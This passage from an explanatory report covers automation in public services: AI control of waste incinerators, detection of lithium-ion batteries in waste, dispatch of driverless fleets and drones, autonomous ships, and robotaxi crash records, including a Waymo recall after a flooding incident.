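In a typical municipal incinerator, a crane lifts waste from a storage pit into a hopper, and a ram pushes it onto a moving grate. The waste dries, burns and turns to ash as it travels. Fans blow primary air through the grate from below and secondary air into the gases above. The heat from the fire boils water to make steam for a turbine.

The heat content of the waste depends strongly on its moisture. Suppose the dry material yields 18 megajoules per kilogram. If a fraction w of the load is water, each kilogram yields about

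18 × (1 − w) − 2.4 × w megajoules,

because the water does not burn and evaporating it uses up heat. A furnace that burns 10 tonnes an hour then releases about 27 megawatts when the waste is 40 per cent water, but only 19 when it is 55 per cent water. The same weight of rubbish gives almost a third less heat.

An automatic combustion control system is designed to keep steam flow steady by adjusting the ram, the grate speed and the two air supplies. It relies mainly on three readings. Steam flow indicates how much heat the fire is producing, oxygen in the exhaust gas indicates how much air is left over, and carbon monoxide indicates incomplete burning.

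| Steam | Oxygen | Carbon monoxide | Likely cause | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Little change | Too little waste on the grate | Feed faster |
| Falls | Rises | Little change at first, then rises as the furnace cools | Wet waste that has not caught fire | Feed more slowly and blow more warm air from below |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | Dry, energy-rich waste burning too fast | Feed more slowly, with less air below and more above |

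An empty grate and a grate loaded with wet waste produce the same readings at first, but they need opposite changes to the feed. If the controller responds to falling steam by adding more wet waste, the pile grows until it dries out and catches fire all at once. The steam then surges, the fire runs short of oxygen, and carbon monoxide rises. Kanadevia's *Waste-to-Energy plants* describes how skilled operators constantly watch images from inside the furnace and adjust the settings to avoid this.

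A sealed gas cylinder in a furnace heats up until it bursts, and the blast is over before a fan or grate can respond, so better combustion control doesn't help. Discarded nitrous oxide cylinders have exploded in several European incinerators. Operators have to keep cylinders out of the hopper, keep people away from furnace openings and build the furnace to survive the explosions that still happen.

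European Union law requires the exhaust gas of a waste incinerator to stay at 850 °C or more for at least two seconds, and the plant must automatically stop feeding in waste if the temperature falls below that. An AI combustion controller that misjudged a wet load could still disrupt combustion, but it should not be able to keep adding waste once the temperature drops below the limit.

### What AI does in the pit and the furnace

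Japanese manufacturers have done much of the work on automating incinerators, partly because experienced operators are hard to find. Much of their effort goes into the crane that mixes the waste, because well-mixed waste burns more predictably. Kawasaki photographs the pit in two bands of near-infrared light, one that water absorbs and one that it barely affects, and computes a moisture index from the difference. In one map of a pit, the index ranged from 31.6 to 47.3. The crane then moves waste around to even out the moisture.

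In *Development of Advanced Automated Crane Operation System*, Terasawa, Momose and colleagues (2026) describe a Mitsubishi crane that scores waste by its density, its storage time and how often the crane has mixed it. They report that automatic mixing made the heat content and steam flow steadier. At Funabashi, near Tokyo, the engineer Ito reports that an image-recognition system ran the crane automatically about 90 per cent of the time in a six-day trial and kept up that rate for more than half a year afterwards. Mixing evens out moisture well, but it does not make a gas cylinder safe, and dropping a damaged battery from a crane may set it off.

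Kawasaki trains its furnace AI on process data, images of the fire and a record of what operators did by hand. When the current situation resembles one in which operators stepped in, the AI calls for the same action. It can thus learn skills that operators may find hard to explain. But it has no good precedent for a load of waste unlike any in the record, so plants keep the conventional combustion control underneath it.

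In trials, furnaces have run for long periods with little manual control. Kawasaki's trial at the Chita plant in central Japan ran for two weeks without manual operation, while staff at a remote centre monitored the plant around the clock. At Mito, a furnace with AI from Hitachi Zosen (now Kanadevia) ran stably for about 73 days in a trial in 2021 and 2022, and manual operations fell by 86 per cent. Hino and colleagues report that at the plant that now runs with one operator per shift, Mitsubishi's system controlled steam flow and exhaust gases at least as well as operators did by hand.

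All of these results come from companies that build or sell the equipment, and people were present at every plant. Mitsubishi's system was out of use for 6 per cent of operating hours, which would be more than 500 hours a year in a furnace that ran all year. The number of manual operations is also a poor measure of risk. If the AI takes over the easy corrections, the 14 or 24 per cent that remain are probably the difficult ones, and nobody has published what would have happened without an operator to make them.

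Remote staff can't replace everyone on site. In early 2021 Kawasaki ran a plant from its remote centre, which received the same screens and camera images as the plant's own control room. But staff at the centre could not see the condition of each machine in the machine room, so the plant still needed people on site.

### Why batteries catch fire, and how often

A lithium-ion battery contains two electrodes with a thin separator between them. According to *市町村におけるリチウムイオン電池等の適正処理に関する方針と対策集* (2026), a guide for municipalities from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, waste machinery can crush the battery so that the electrodes touch. This releases heat, the liquid inside is flammable, and the burning cell produces its own oxygen. Some crushed batteries only get warm or give off gas. In others, the heat builds up gradually, so the fire may start further down the line than the machine that crushed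 the battery.

Japanese municipalities reported 36,760 incidents of smoke or fire from lithium batteries during waste collection and disposal in the year to March 2026, 13,692 more than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Lithium Battery Fires Hit Record High in Japan in FY 2025* (2026). Power banks were the most common cause, followed by heated tobacco products.

Very few of these incidents become large fires. Of about 23,000 incidents in the year to March 2025, fire brigades had to put out 74, or roughly 1 in 300. Staff put out 9,849 fires by hand, and in many other cases sprinklers dealt with the fire or there was only smoke. Three years earlier, there were about 11,100 incidents and 49 fires that needed the brigade, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *市町村におけるリチウム蓄電池等の適正処理に関する方針と対策の通知について* (2025). Incidents had roughly doubled, while fires that needed the brigade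 rose by about half.

Other countries count these fires differently. In Germany, a waste industry association estimates that sorting plants have more than 10,000 fires a year, about 80 per cent of them from lithium-ion batteries, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Fewer battery fires in recycling plants thanks to sensor-based waste sorting*. Circular Online's *Fire brigades called to one lithium-ion battery fire every five hours* reports that in Britain the National Fire Chiefs Council recorded over 1,200 battery-related fires in waste vehicles and facilities in 2023–24, up 71 per cent. Yet Tyne and Wear Fire and Rescue Service's *TWFRS Freedom of Information Request Lithium Batteries Details* (2026) lists only one lithium battery fire at a waste recycling centre in three years. Fire-service records omit fires that plant staff put out themselves, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking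 countries.

### Finding the battery before the crusher does

A camera cannot see a battery inside a toy or under a sheet of cardboard, so most detection systems use X-rays. In the German system DangerSort, waste passes under an X-ray source on a belt moving at up to 3 metres a second. A neural network adapted from driverless cars identifies suspected batteries, and a row of air nozzles blows them into a separate chamber. Timing is critical because the detector in *Battery detection of XRay images using transfer learning* (Abou Baker, Rohrschneider and Handmann, 2026) takes 22 milliseconds per image, and a belt at DangerSort's top speed moves about 7 centimetres in that time. Battery size is another difficulty, because the same nozzles may have to move a button cell or a ten-kilogram e-bike battery.

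Abou Baker and colleagues detected 92 per cent of the batteries in their test images, and 89 per cent of the small cylindrical ones, but the images showed airport baggage, which is tidier than rubbish. The review *Research Progress on Recycling Technology of Spent Lithium-Ion Battery Electrodes* reports that an earlier study of 532 discarded electronic devices detected 91 per cent of those containing batteries. The waste company Lobbe, which helped develop DangerSort and now uses it, reports a yield above 90 per cent on packaging waste. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European project GRINNER reports 99 per cent for its prototype but does not describe the test. A realistic figure for mixed waste is therefore probably above 90 per cent at best, and 95 per cent is a fair assumption for a good system.

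Suppose 2,000 batteries a day reach a large plant and one undetected battery in 10,000 ignites. A system that detects 95 per cent of the batteries would miss 100 a day, leading to a fire about every 100 days.

| Batteries detected | Missed per day | Average time between fires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 5 days |
| 90% | 200 | 50 days |
| 95% | 100 | 100 days |
| 99% | 20 | 500 days |

Even with 95 per cent detection, the plant has only about a 3 per cent chance of going a year without a fire. The ignition rate is an assumption and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For comparison, Takamatsu City in western Japan reported in a leaflet 159 cases of smoke or fire at its waste plants in a year, or one every 2.3 days.

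The table also assumes that no battery ignites before it reaches the scanner. The detector cannot prevent fires that start earlier, in the truck or when a loader drives over the heap. If half of the ignitions happen that early, the plant would have a fire every nine or ten days, and raising detection from 95 to 99 per cent would barely change that.

Visia, a startup, sells X-ray detectors to recycling plants. *Visia X-ray tech helps prevent MRF battery fires* (Snowden, 2025) reports the company's claim of 94 to 98 per cent accuracy on hazardous objects it planted in the waste. Yet according to Visia's own analysis, fires and other overheating incidents often fall by only 30 to 50 per cent. Planted objects may be easier to detect than real ones, some alerts may come too late for staff to act on, and some fires have other causes. Visia does not release figures for individual sites, so outsiders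 cannot tell which explanation is right. For a city deciding whether to buy a detector, the fall in fires is a better guide than the accuracy figure.

A rival seller, WeSort.AI, reports a much larger improvement at a plant in Albstadt, Germany. According to Global Recycling's *Fire Reduction by Employing AI* (2025), the plant had one battery fire in about six and a half weeks with the detector, compared with 17 in the same weeks a year earlier. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. But with only one fire in the second period, the true reduction could plausibly be only about 60 per cent, and the waste or the working methods may have changed between the two summers.

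False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If the belt carries a million objects a day and the system wrongly ejects 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it removes about 10,000 of them along with 1,900 batteries. Someone then has to handle a container in which about one object in six is a fire hazard.

Because every detector misses some batteries, plants also need to catch fires early. The Japanese environment ministry's *リチウム蓄電池等対策に係る対策事例集* (2025) describes how the city of Machida added spray nozzles and lowered the carbon monoxide level that triggers them. Kitakyushu put temperature sensors above a conveyor. These devices contain little or no AI, but they are probably why so few Japanese incidents need the fire brigade. If 1 in 300 fires in the imaginary plant escaped control, a fire every 100 days would mean a serious one about every 80 years. Without the battery detector, there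 would be a serious fire every four years. Both figures depend on the sprinklers' reliability on demand, which is the probability that they work when a fire starts.

The cheapest measures against battery fires come even earlier in the process. About 40 per cent of Japanese municipalities remove batteries by hand before processing, and 38 per cent carry waste likely to contain them on flatbed trucks that do not compress the load. Collecting batteries separately also prevents fires in the trucks, which scanners at the plant cannot do.

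### When collection stops

Shutting down a burning sorting line is the right response, but waste keeps arriving. If an incinerator burns 240 tonnes a day and its pit has room for another 1,000, it can stop for about four days before trucks have nowhere to unload. After a battery fire in 2020, the plant at Ageo, north of Tokyo, was out of action for nine and a half months. The ministry estimates that battery fires cost Japan about 10 billion yen in the year to March 2022, including payments to other municipalities for treating the waste.

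Uncollected waste attracts rats and flies, blocks drains and can catch fire. In March 2025 Birmingham, England, declared a major incident when a strike left about 17,000 tonnes of rubbish on its streets. A failed routing system or a grounded fleet of driverless trucks could leave as much uncollected. Before laying off its drivers, a city that automates collection therefore needs spare trucks that people can drive, printed routes and an agreement with a neighbouring plant.

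## Coordinating fleets on land, in the air and at sea

Fleets of driverless vehicles usually use separate software to drive each vehicle and to coordinate them all. A refuse truck's own computer handles the next few seconds of driving, such as braking when a child runs in front of it. A computer in a data centre usually does most of the coordination, such as deciding which truck goes to which street over the next minutes or hours.

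A bad coordination decision usually just slows the service, but it is dangerous when it sends cars towards a flooded underpass or puts faulty software in every car.

### What fleet software does

The most frequent decision is which vehicle takes which trip. For example, suppose three cars and three passengers are at different points along a long street. The table shows how many minutes each car needs to reach each passenger.

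| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passenger 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Car B | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Car C | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The passengers call a few seconds apart, in that order. A dispatcher that always sends the nearest free car gives B to passenger 1 and C to passenger 2, which leaves A to drive 15 minutes to passenger 3. The three wait 21 minutes in total. If the dispatcher considers all three calls together, it sends A to passenger 1, B to passenger 2 and C to passenger 3, and the total wait is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 minutes.

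In general, the program looks for the plan that minimises

Σ c_ij · x_ij,

where c_ij is the time car i needs to reach passenger j, and x_ij is 1 if the car takes that passenger and 0 if not. Each car takes one passenger and each passenger gets one car. Three cars allow only six plans, but twenty cars and twenty passengers allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Fortunately, mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best plan without trying them all, and a modern computer can do it for a thousand cars in seconds.

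The joint plan also has drawbacks. Passenger 1 waits twice as long as under the nearest-car rule, and the dispatcher has to either hold the first request until the others arrive or redirect B when it is already on the way. Minimising the total can also be unfair. When there are more requests than cars, the program saves the most time by leaving out whoever lives farthest away, and it may do so every evening. A limit on the longest wait would prevent this, but somebody has to choose the limit, as with the weights for the Danish sea gates.

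Between trips, the software sends empty cars to places where it predicts demand. This shortens waits but adds traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Some empty driving is unavoidable because cars have to reach their next passengers and their chargers.

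Charging is a scheduling problem too. Suppose 1,000 cars each use 60 kilowatt-hours a day. If they all charge between midnight and 5 a.m., when few people travel, they draw 12 megawatts. Spreading the charging over the whole day cuts this to 2.5 megawatts, so the operator needs a much smaller grid connection, but some cars are then plugged in at rush hour. Charging only at night also leaves the batteries emptiest late in the evening, which would be a problem if people had to evacuate then.

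When a street closes, cars that each choose their own detour may all choose the same one. If 200 cars turn into a side street that can take ten extra cars a minute, the last gets through after 20 minutes. Fleet software can divide its own cars among several streets, but it can't control other cars.

Fleet software also distributes new maps and driving software, so a mistake can reach every vehicle. Operators can reduce the risk by releasing an update to a few vehicles first, but a small trial is likely to miss rare faults. If 40 cars out of 4,000 run the new version for a week, the trial covers 280 car-days. A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 car-days has about a 75 per cent chance of not appearing in that trial. Once all 4,000 cars had the update, it would appear about four times a day.

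The trial must also include the conditions that trigger the fault. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon because their laser sensors misread rain as the ground and the propellers shut down while the drones were more than 60 metres up. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that federal investigators found a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. A trial of that update in the Arizona desert, where Amazon was delivering parcels, could easily have missed the fault.

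### Robotaxi fleets in late 2026

Waymo has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) includes Bloomberg's breakdown by city. Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, began carrying passengers in 2025.

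In China, the main operators are Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, gives an exact count of its vehicles. Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) gives a single number for WeRide's fleet, which may include its buses and street sweepers. Baidu's third-quarter results, as reported in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), give the cities and distance covered but no vehicle count.

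| Operator | Vehicles | Date | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | October 2026 | 15 US metropolitan areas, including San Francisco (over 1,200), Los Angeles (over 900), Phoenix (over 500) and Austin (over 300) |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and others; trial rides without a driver in Zagreb |
| WeRide | Over 1,800 | 31 July 2026 | More than 60 cities in 13 countries |
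| Apollo Go | No figure | October 2026 | 30 cities, including Shenzhen and Dubai; tests in London and Hong Kong |

Pony.ai may now have more cars than Apollo Go, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) calls the largest robotaxi operator in China. Apollo Go's vehicles covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or about 370,000 a day. If each vehicle drove between 150 and 300 kilometres a day, the fleet had between 1,200 and 2,500 vehicles.

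Fleet-size targets also warrant some caution. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would require doubling its fleet in about ten weeks.

Waymo's robotaxis completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard. With more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, that is an average of at most about 24 rides per car per day.

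Sometimes one company makes the driving software and another coordinates the cars. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers order a Waymo through Uber. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese firms abroad mostly supply the technology and leave local partners to run the fleet. When the police close a bridge, the notice may therefore have to pass through two or three companies before it reaches a car.

### When communication is lost

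Coordination depends on radio links, which can fail in the same storm that makes coordination urgent. How a fleet behaves after losing these links depends on where its decisions are made.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens when communication is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One computer assigns every vehicle its task and route | Vehicles get no new instructions and have to follow a fallback plan stored on board |
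| Distributed | Vehicles or their operators exchange plans and follow common rules | Those still connected carry on, but they no longer know what the missing ones intend |
| Mixed | A central computer assigns tasks, and each vehicle drives itself | Vehicles can finish the present task safely but get no new one, and closures go unreported |

Robotaxi fleets use the mixed arrangement, which resembles the nested control loops of a waterworks. A car that loses its link in a tunnel can still brake and steer, but it can't get help from a remote assistant in a situation it can't handle.

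Distributed systems have no single computer whose failure stops everything, but they can make conflicting decisions when communication fails. If a broken link splits a fleet into two groups while a charging bay is free, both groups may send a car because neither can see the other's booking. The system can prevent this by requiring a majority of all vehicles to confirm each booking, but then the smaller group can book nothing until the link returns. The computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that while a network is split, any shared record must either refuse some requests or risk contradicting itself. Refusing requests is clearly the better choice when drones are booking airspace, because a double booking could cause a collision, whereas two cars sent to one charger are only a nuisance.

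### Keeping drones apart

Air traffic controllers use radar and radio to keep airliners apart. They could not do this for thousands of delivery drones, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen a distributed system without controllers. In the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, operators share their plans through a network of automated systems and are responsible for keeping their drones apart, within limits the agency sets.

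Each operator uses a service supplier, either its own software or another company's. FAA's *Listening Session Industry* describes a process in which the operator picks an area and a time slot and submits its intended flight. The supplier checks it against the other intended flights, and the operator changes it if there is a conflict. An intended flight is a sequence of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. Two blocks conflict only if they overlap in area, height and time.

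Suppose one drone has reserved the air above a road junction between 40 and 70 metres from 12.00 to 12.02. Another wants to cross the junction at 60 metres from 12.01 to 12.03. The second operator can wait a minute, climb above 70 metres or fly around the reserved airspace. To find such conflicts, suppliers check a shared index of which suppliers have flights planned nearby, then fetch the details from one another. The index rejects a new flight unless the supplier submitting it has read every current plan that might overlap. A supplier that loses its connection therefore cannot get new flights accepted, but the airspace its airborne drones have reserved stays reserved.

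The FAA accepted the first two such services, from the delivery companies Zipline and Wing, in July 2024. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that Wing and a competitor, Flytrex, made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace near Dallas in January and February 2026 without a conflict. By the calculation used for the Rotterdam barrier, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that conflicts affected fewer than 1 flight in 2,700. But the figure covers only conflicts between flight plans, and a drone can leave its planned route. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists monitoring whether drones keep to their plans among the capabilities still to be added.

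The system also covers only those who take part in it. Helicopters, gliders and crop dusters also fly low but do not reserve blocks of air, so every drone operator needs a separate way to avoid them. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that most operators rely on ADS-B, a radio signal with which many crewed aircraft broadcast their position at least once a second. Radar updates only every 5 to 12 seconds, in which time a light aircraft at 50 metres a second travels 250 to 600 metres. But some aircraft carry no ADS-B transmitter, and the FAA bars most drones from transmitting the signal in case their numbers overload the frequencies, so a helicopter pilot gets no warning of the drone. Cameras, microphones or ground radar can detect aircraft that broadcast nothing, and aviation groups told the auditors that combining ADS-B with one of these would be safest.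 But extra equipment on board adds weight.

### Rules for flight beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, a drone pilot must normally keep the drone in sight. Delivery companies need a waiver or an exemption to fly beyond that range, and GAO counted more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025. The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

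The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. Small drones must currently yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone, with exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The change would encourage pilots to carry transmitters, which would help. Until they do, a pilot who may be unable to see the drone would be responsible for avoiding a collision, and GAO's interviewees said small drones are especially hard to see. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January 2026.

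The European Union has had common rules for longer. Flights beyond the pilot's sight belong to its "specific" category. The operator normally has to assess the risks on the ground and in the air before the national authority authorises the operation. For some simple flights in sparsely populated areas, the operator only has to submit a declaration. Since January 2023, EU countries have been able to designate zones called U-space, where every drone flight needs an automated authorisation. If flights of equal priority conflict, the first to apply gets the slot. Crewed aircraft in these zones must make their position known electronically unless air traffic control is handling them. Countries have been slow to designate such zones, so most long-distance drone flights in Europe still need individual authorisation.

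### Two drones and one crane

On the morning of 1 October 2025 an Amazon delivery drone hit the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Nine minutes later a second drone hit the same crane. Nobody was hurt, though a battery caught fire.

Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles from rooftops twice a day. They finished the morning scan at about 06.58 and found none, and the crane went up between 07.30 and 08.00. The next scan was due around midday, so a new obstacle could stand in the flight path for about five hours before anybody looked. Sharing flight plans would not have helped, because they don't include cranes.

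The second collision was a failure of coordination. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* puts the first drone's last recorded data at 09.49.03. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the federal investigators' records, the second drone left the depot at 09.56.25, more than seven minutes later, and hit the crane at about 09.58. A rule that keeps drones on the ground when another on the same route loses contact would have prevented this. It would cause some needless delays, since a weak radio link can also break contact, but a late parcel does little harm. Amazon paused deliveries in the area, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported the next day that they would restart that Friday.

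### Ships without a crew on board

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | Control | Crew on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Some automated functions; the crew operates the ship and can take over | Yes |
| Two | From another location | Yes, and able to take over |
| Three | From another location | No |
| Four | The ship's own system decides and acts | No |

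The degrees are a rough guide, because a ship may change degree during a voyage. It might cross open water by itself and take on a pilot for the harbour.

International shipping law is written for ships with a crew on board. The collision rules require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing", and lawyers can argue about whether a camera and a microphone satisfy that. The IMO has therefore been writing a separate code for autonomous ships, which sets goals and leaves designers to show how they meet them, much as a safety case does. The code keeps a human master responsible for each ship, though the master may be ashore. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO was due to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

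The code is for cargo ships on international voyages, so most of the boats a city might automate, such as harbour ferries and small survey boats, come under national rules instead. In Stockholm, the electric ferry *Estelle* began carrying passengers across a short stretch of water between two islands in June 2023. It is about 12 metres long and carries some 25 people. Its software uses radar, cameras and laser sensors to steer the crossing and dock, while a captain on board supervises. This is still degree one on the IMO's scale. Short, repeated crossings suit automation because the route hardly changes, but kayaks and swimmers do not broadcast their positions, so the ferry has to detect them itself.

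### Stopping, landing and drifting

A car that cannot continue can usually brake to a halt within seconds. It may then block an ambulance, and hundreds of stopped cars can paralyse a district, but a stopped car needs no further control, whereas a drone or boat that cannot continue must still be controlled.

A drone needs a free place to land before its battery runs out. Suppose a squall sends 20 drones back to a depot with two landing pads, and each landing occupies a pad for a minute. The last pair finishes landing after ten minutes, so every drone needs ten minutes of reserve power on top of its flight home, or a second place to land. The dispatcher has to ensure this before launch by limiting how many drones are in the air at once, because a single drone can't make up for a shortage of pads by flying better.

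A boat stays afloat without power, but wind and current move it. In a current of one metre a second, a ferry that loses its motor 300 metres upstream of a bridge drifts to it in five minutes. An anchor may stop the ferry, unless the bottom is too soft or has power cables across it. A boat's safe state may therefore have to be an active one, with a second motor holding its position. That motor needs its own power supply and controls, or the fault that stopped the first may stop it too.

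A single dispatcher for land, air and sea fleets would need different rules for the same alarm. Stopping in place is reasonable for a car on a quiet street, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, and a boat can hold its position only while its motors work.

### Several kinds of vehicle in one operation

Real uses of mixed fleets have been much smaller than the obvious one, a flood response in which drones look for people on roofs, boats fetch them and cars take them to shelter. After Hurricane Wilma in 2005, the roboticist Robin Murphy and her colleagues used a small uncrewed helicopter and an uncrewed boat together to inspect bridges and seawalls at Marco Island, Florida. Human crews operated and coordinated both machines.

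More recent tests have mixed operators rather than types of vehicle. Wing describes a November 2024 demonstration of shared airspace that included commercial drones and the police of Arlington, Texas. In a flood, police drones should have priority over parcel deliveries. But in September 2025, the US paper to the UN's aviation agency also listed prioritisation among the capabilities still to be added.

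There seems to be no public record of a city that dispatches driverless cars, drones and boats from one system during a flood, so this remains a plan. A smaller step, connecting level sensors in the sewers to the dispatcher of a driverless taxi fleet, would probably be more useful. The sensors can show that an underpass is about to flood before any car reaches it, and the dispatcher could then close the road to the whole fleet at once. The sewer operator and the taxi company would have to agree beforehand on who sends the warning and what the cars do if a sensor is broken.

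## Operating limits and the safe stop: the record of robotaxi fleets

A dispatcher that keeps its cars out of a flooded underpass is enforcing an operating limit. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of a city centre, day and night, except in heavy rain. The safety case, which is the argument that the car is safe, covers only that domain.

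The operator can enforce some limits in advance by leaving roads off the map or suspending service before a storm. But floods and road works appear without notice on streets where the car is allowed to drive. The car's software then has to detect that it has reached the edge of its domain and enter a safe state, one it can stay in when it cannot continue. For a road vehicle this usually means stopping, preferably at the kerb.

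### Crashes compared with human drivers

The most detailed comparison of driverless and human crash rates comes from Waymo's own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. For the human benchmark, they used police records of crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas. Both counts include every crash, whoever caused it.

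| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |
| Intersection crashes with any injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated | 91% | 76–98% |

Human drivers would have had about 13 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo had two. The uncertainty interval for this comparison is wide because Waymo had so few of these crashes. Waymo also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had.

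Waymo employs the authors, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check the crash counts because NHTSA publishes the reports. They have to trust the company only for the mileage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, reached a similar result from liability claims. Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

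Robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver on board. This must account for some of the fall in injuries, but it cannot account for most of it, because crashes that set off an airbag, which depend much less on how many people are in the car, fell by a similar amount.

The human benchmark for minor injuries is also partly an estimate. Drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the benchmark to allow for this. If the police records were complete, an 80 per cent reduction would shrink to about 70 per cent, which is still large.

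A robotaxi that is safer than the average driver may still fall short of the stricter British standard of a "careful and competent" driver. On 28 January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into a collision in Santa Monica that injured a child. Waymo said that its car braked hard when the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. A careful driver might already have been driving more slowly near a school.

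In September 2026 Waymo claimed a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats the figure, which lies within the interval of the 2025 study. None of these figures cover Tesla's or Baidu's cars, and the 2025 study does not cover freeways.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would average 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about an even chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than the average human driver. A fleet with half the human death rate would need about a billion miles to show that it was safer. Over that distance, human drivers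 would have about twelve deaths and the fleet about six, a difference just large enough to rule out chance.

Both distances are probably too short, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, where many of the deaths happen and robotaxis do not drive. The count also includes fatal crashes that the robotaxi did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The crash counts against Waymo, as it would against a human driver in the same place, but it is not evidence of how the software drives.

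### Driving on into the water

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road and was washed into Salado Creek. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

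Waymo reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour, and on faster roads like this one the software might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The fault was therefore in how the software was designed to respond to flooding, and better cameras would not have fixed it.

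Waymo's filing does not explain why the software treated faster roads differently. The likely reason is that stopping there is itself risky, because a car behind may not stop in time, and most water on a road is only a puddle. The question is how sure the software has to be before it stops. If p is the probability that the water is impassable, stopping is the better choice when

p × (harm of driving in) > (1 − p) × (harm of a needless stop).

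If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. For water that the software has already classed as possibly impassable, p should be well above that. Even if a needless stop on a fast road were ten times as harmful, the threshold would rise only to about 1 per cent.

Slowing down is a sensible first step because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors time for a closer look. With the half-second reaction and moderate braking assumed earlier for street sweepers, a car needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour and about 18 metres from 20. But slowing down only helps if the car then stops at the edge of the water when it has no evidence that the road is passable. A camera shows the water's surface but not its depth, and the US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches of rushing water can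 carry away most cars. A shield of the kind described for the storm tank could enforce this stop by preventing the car from driving into water of unknown depth at any speed.

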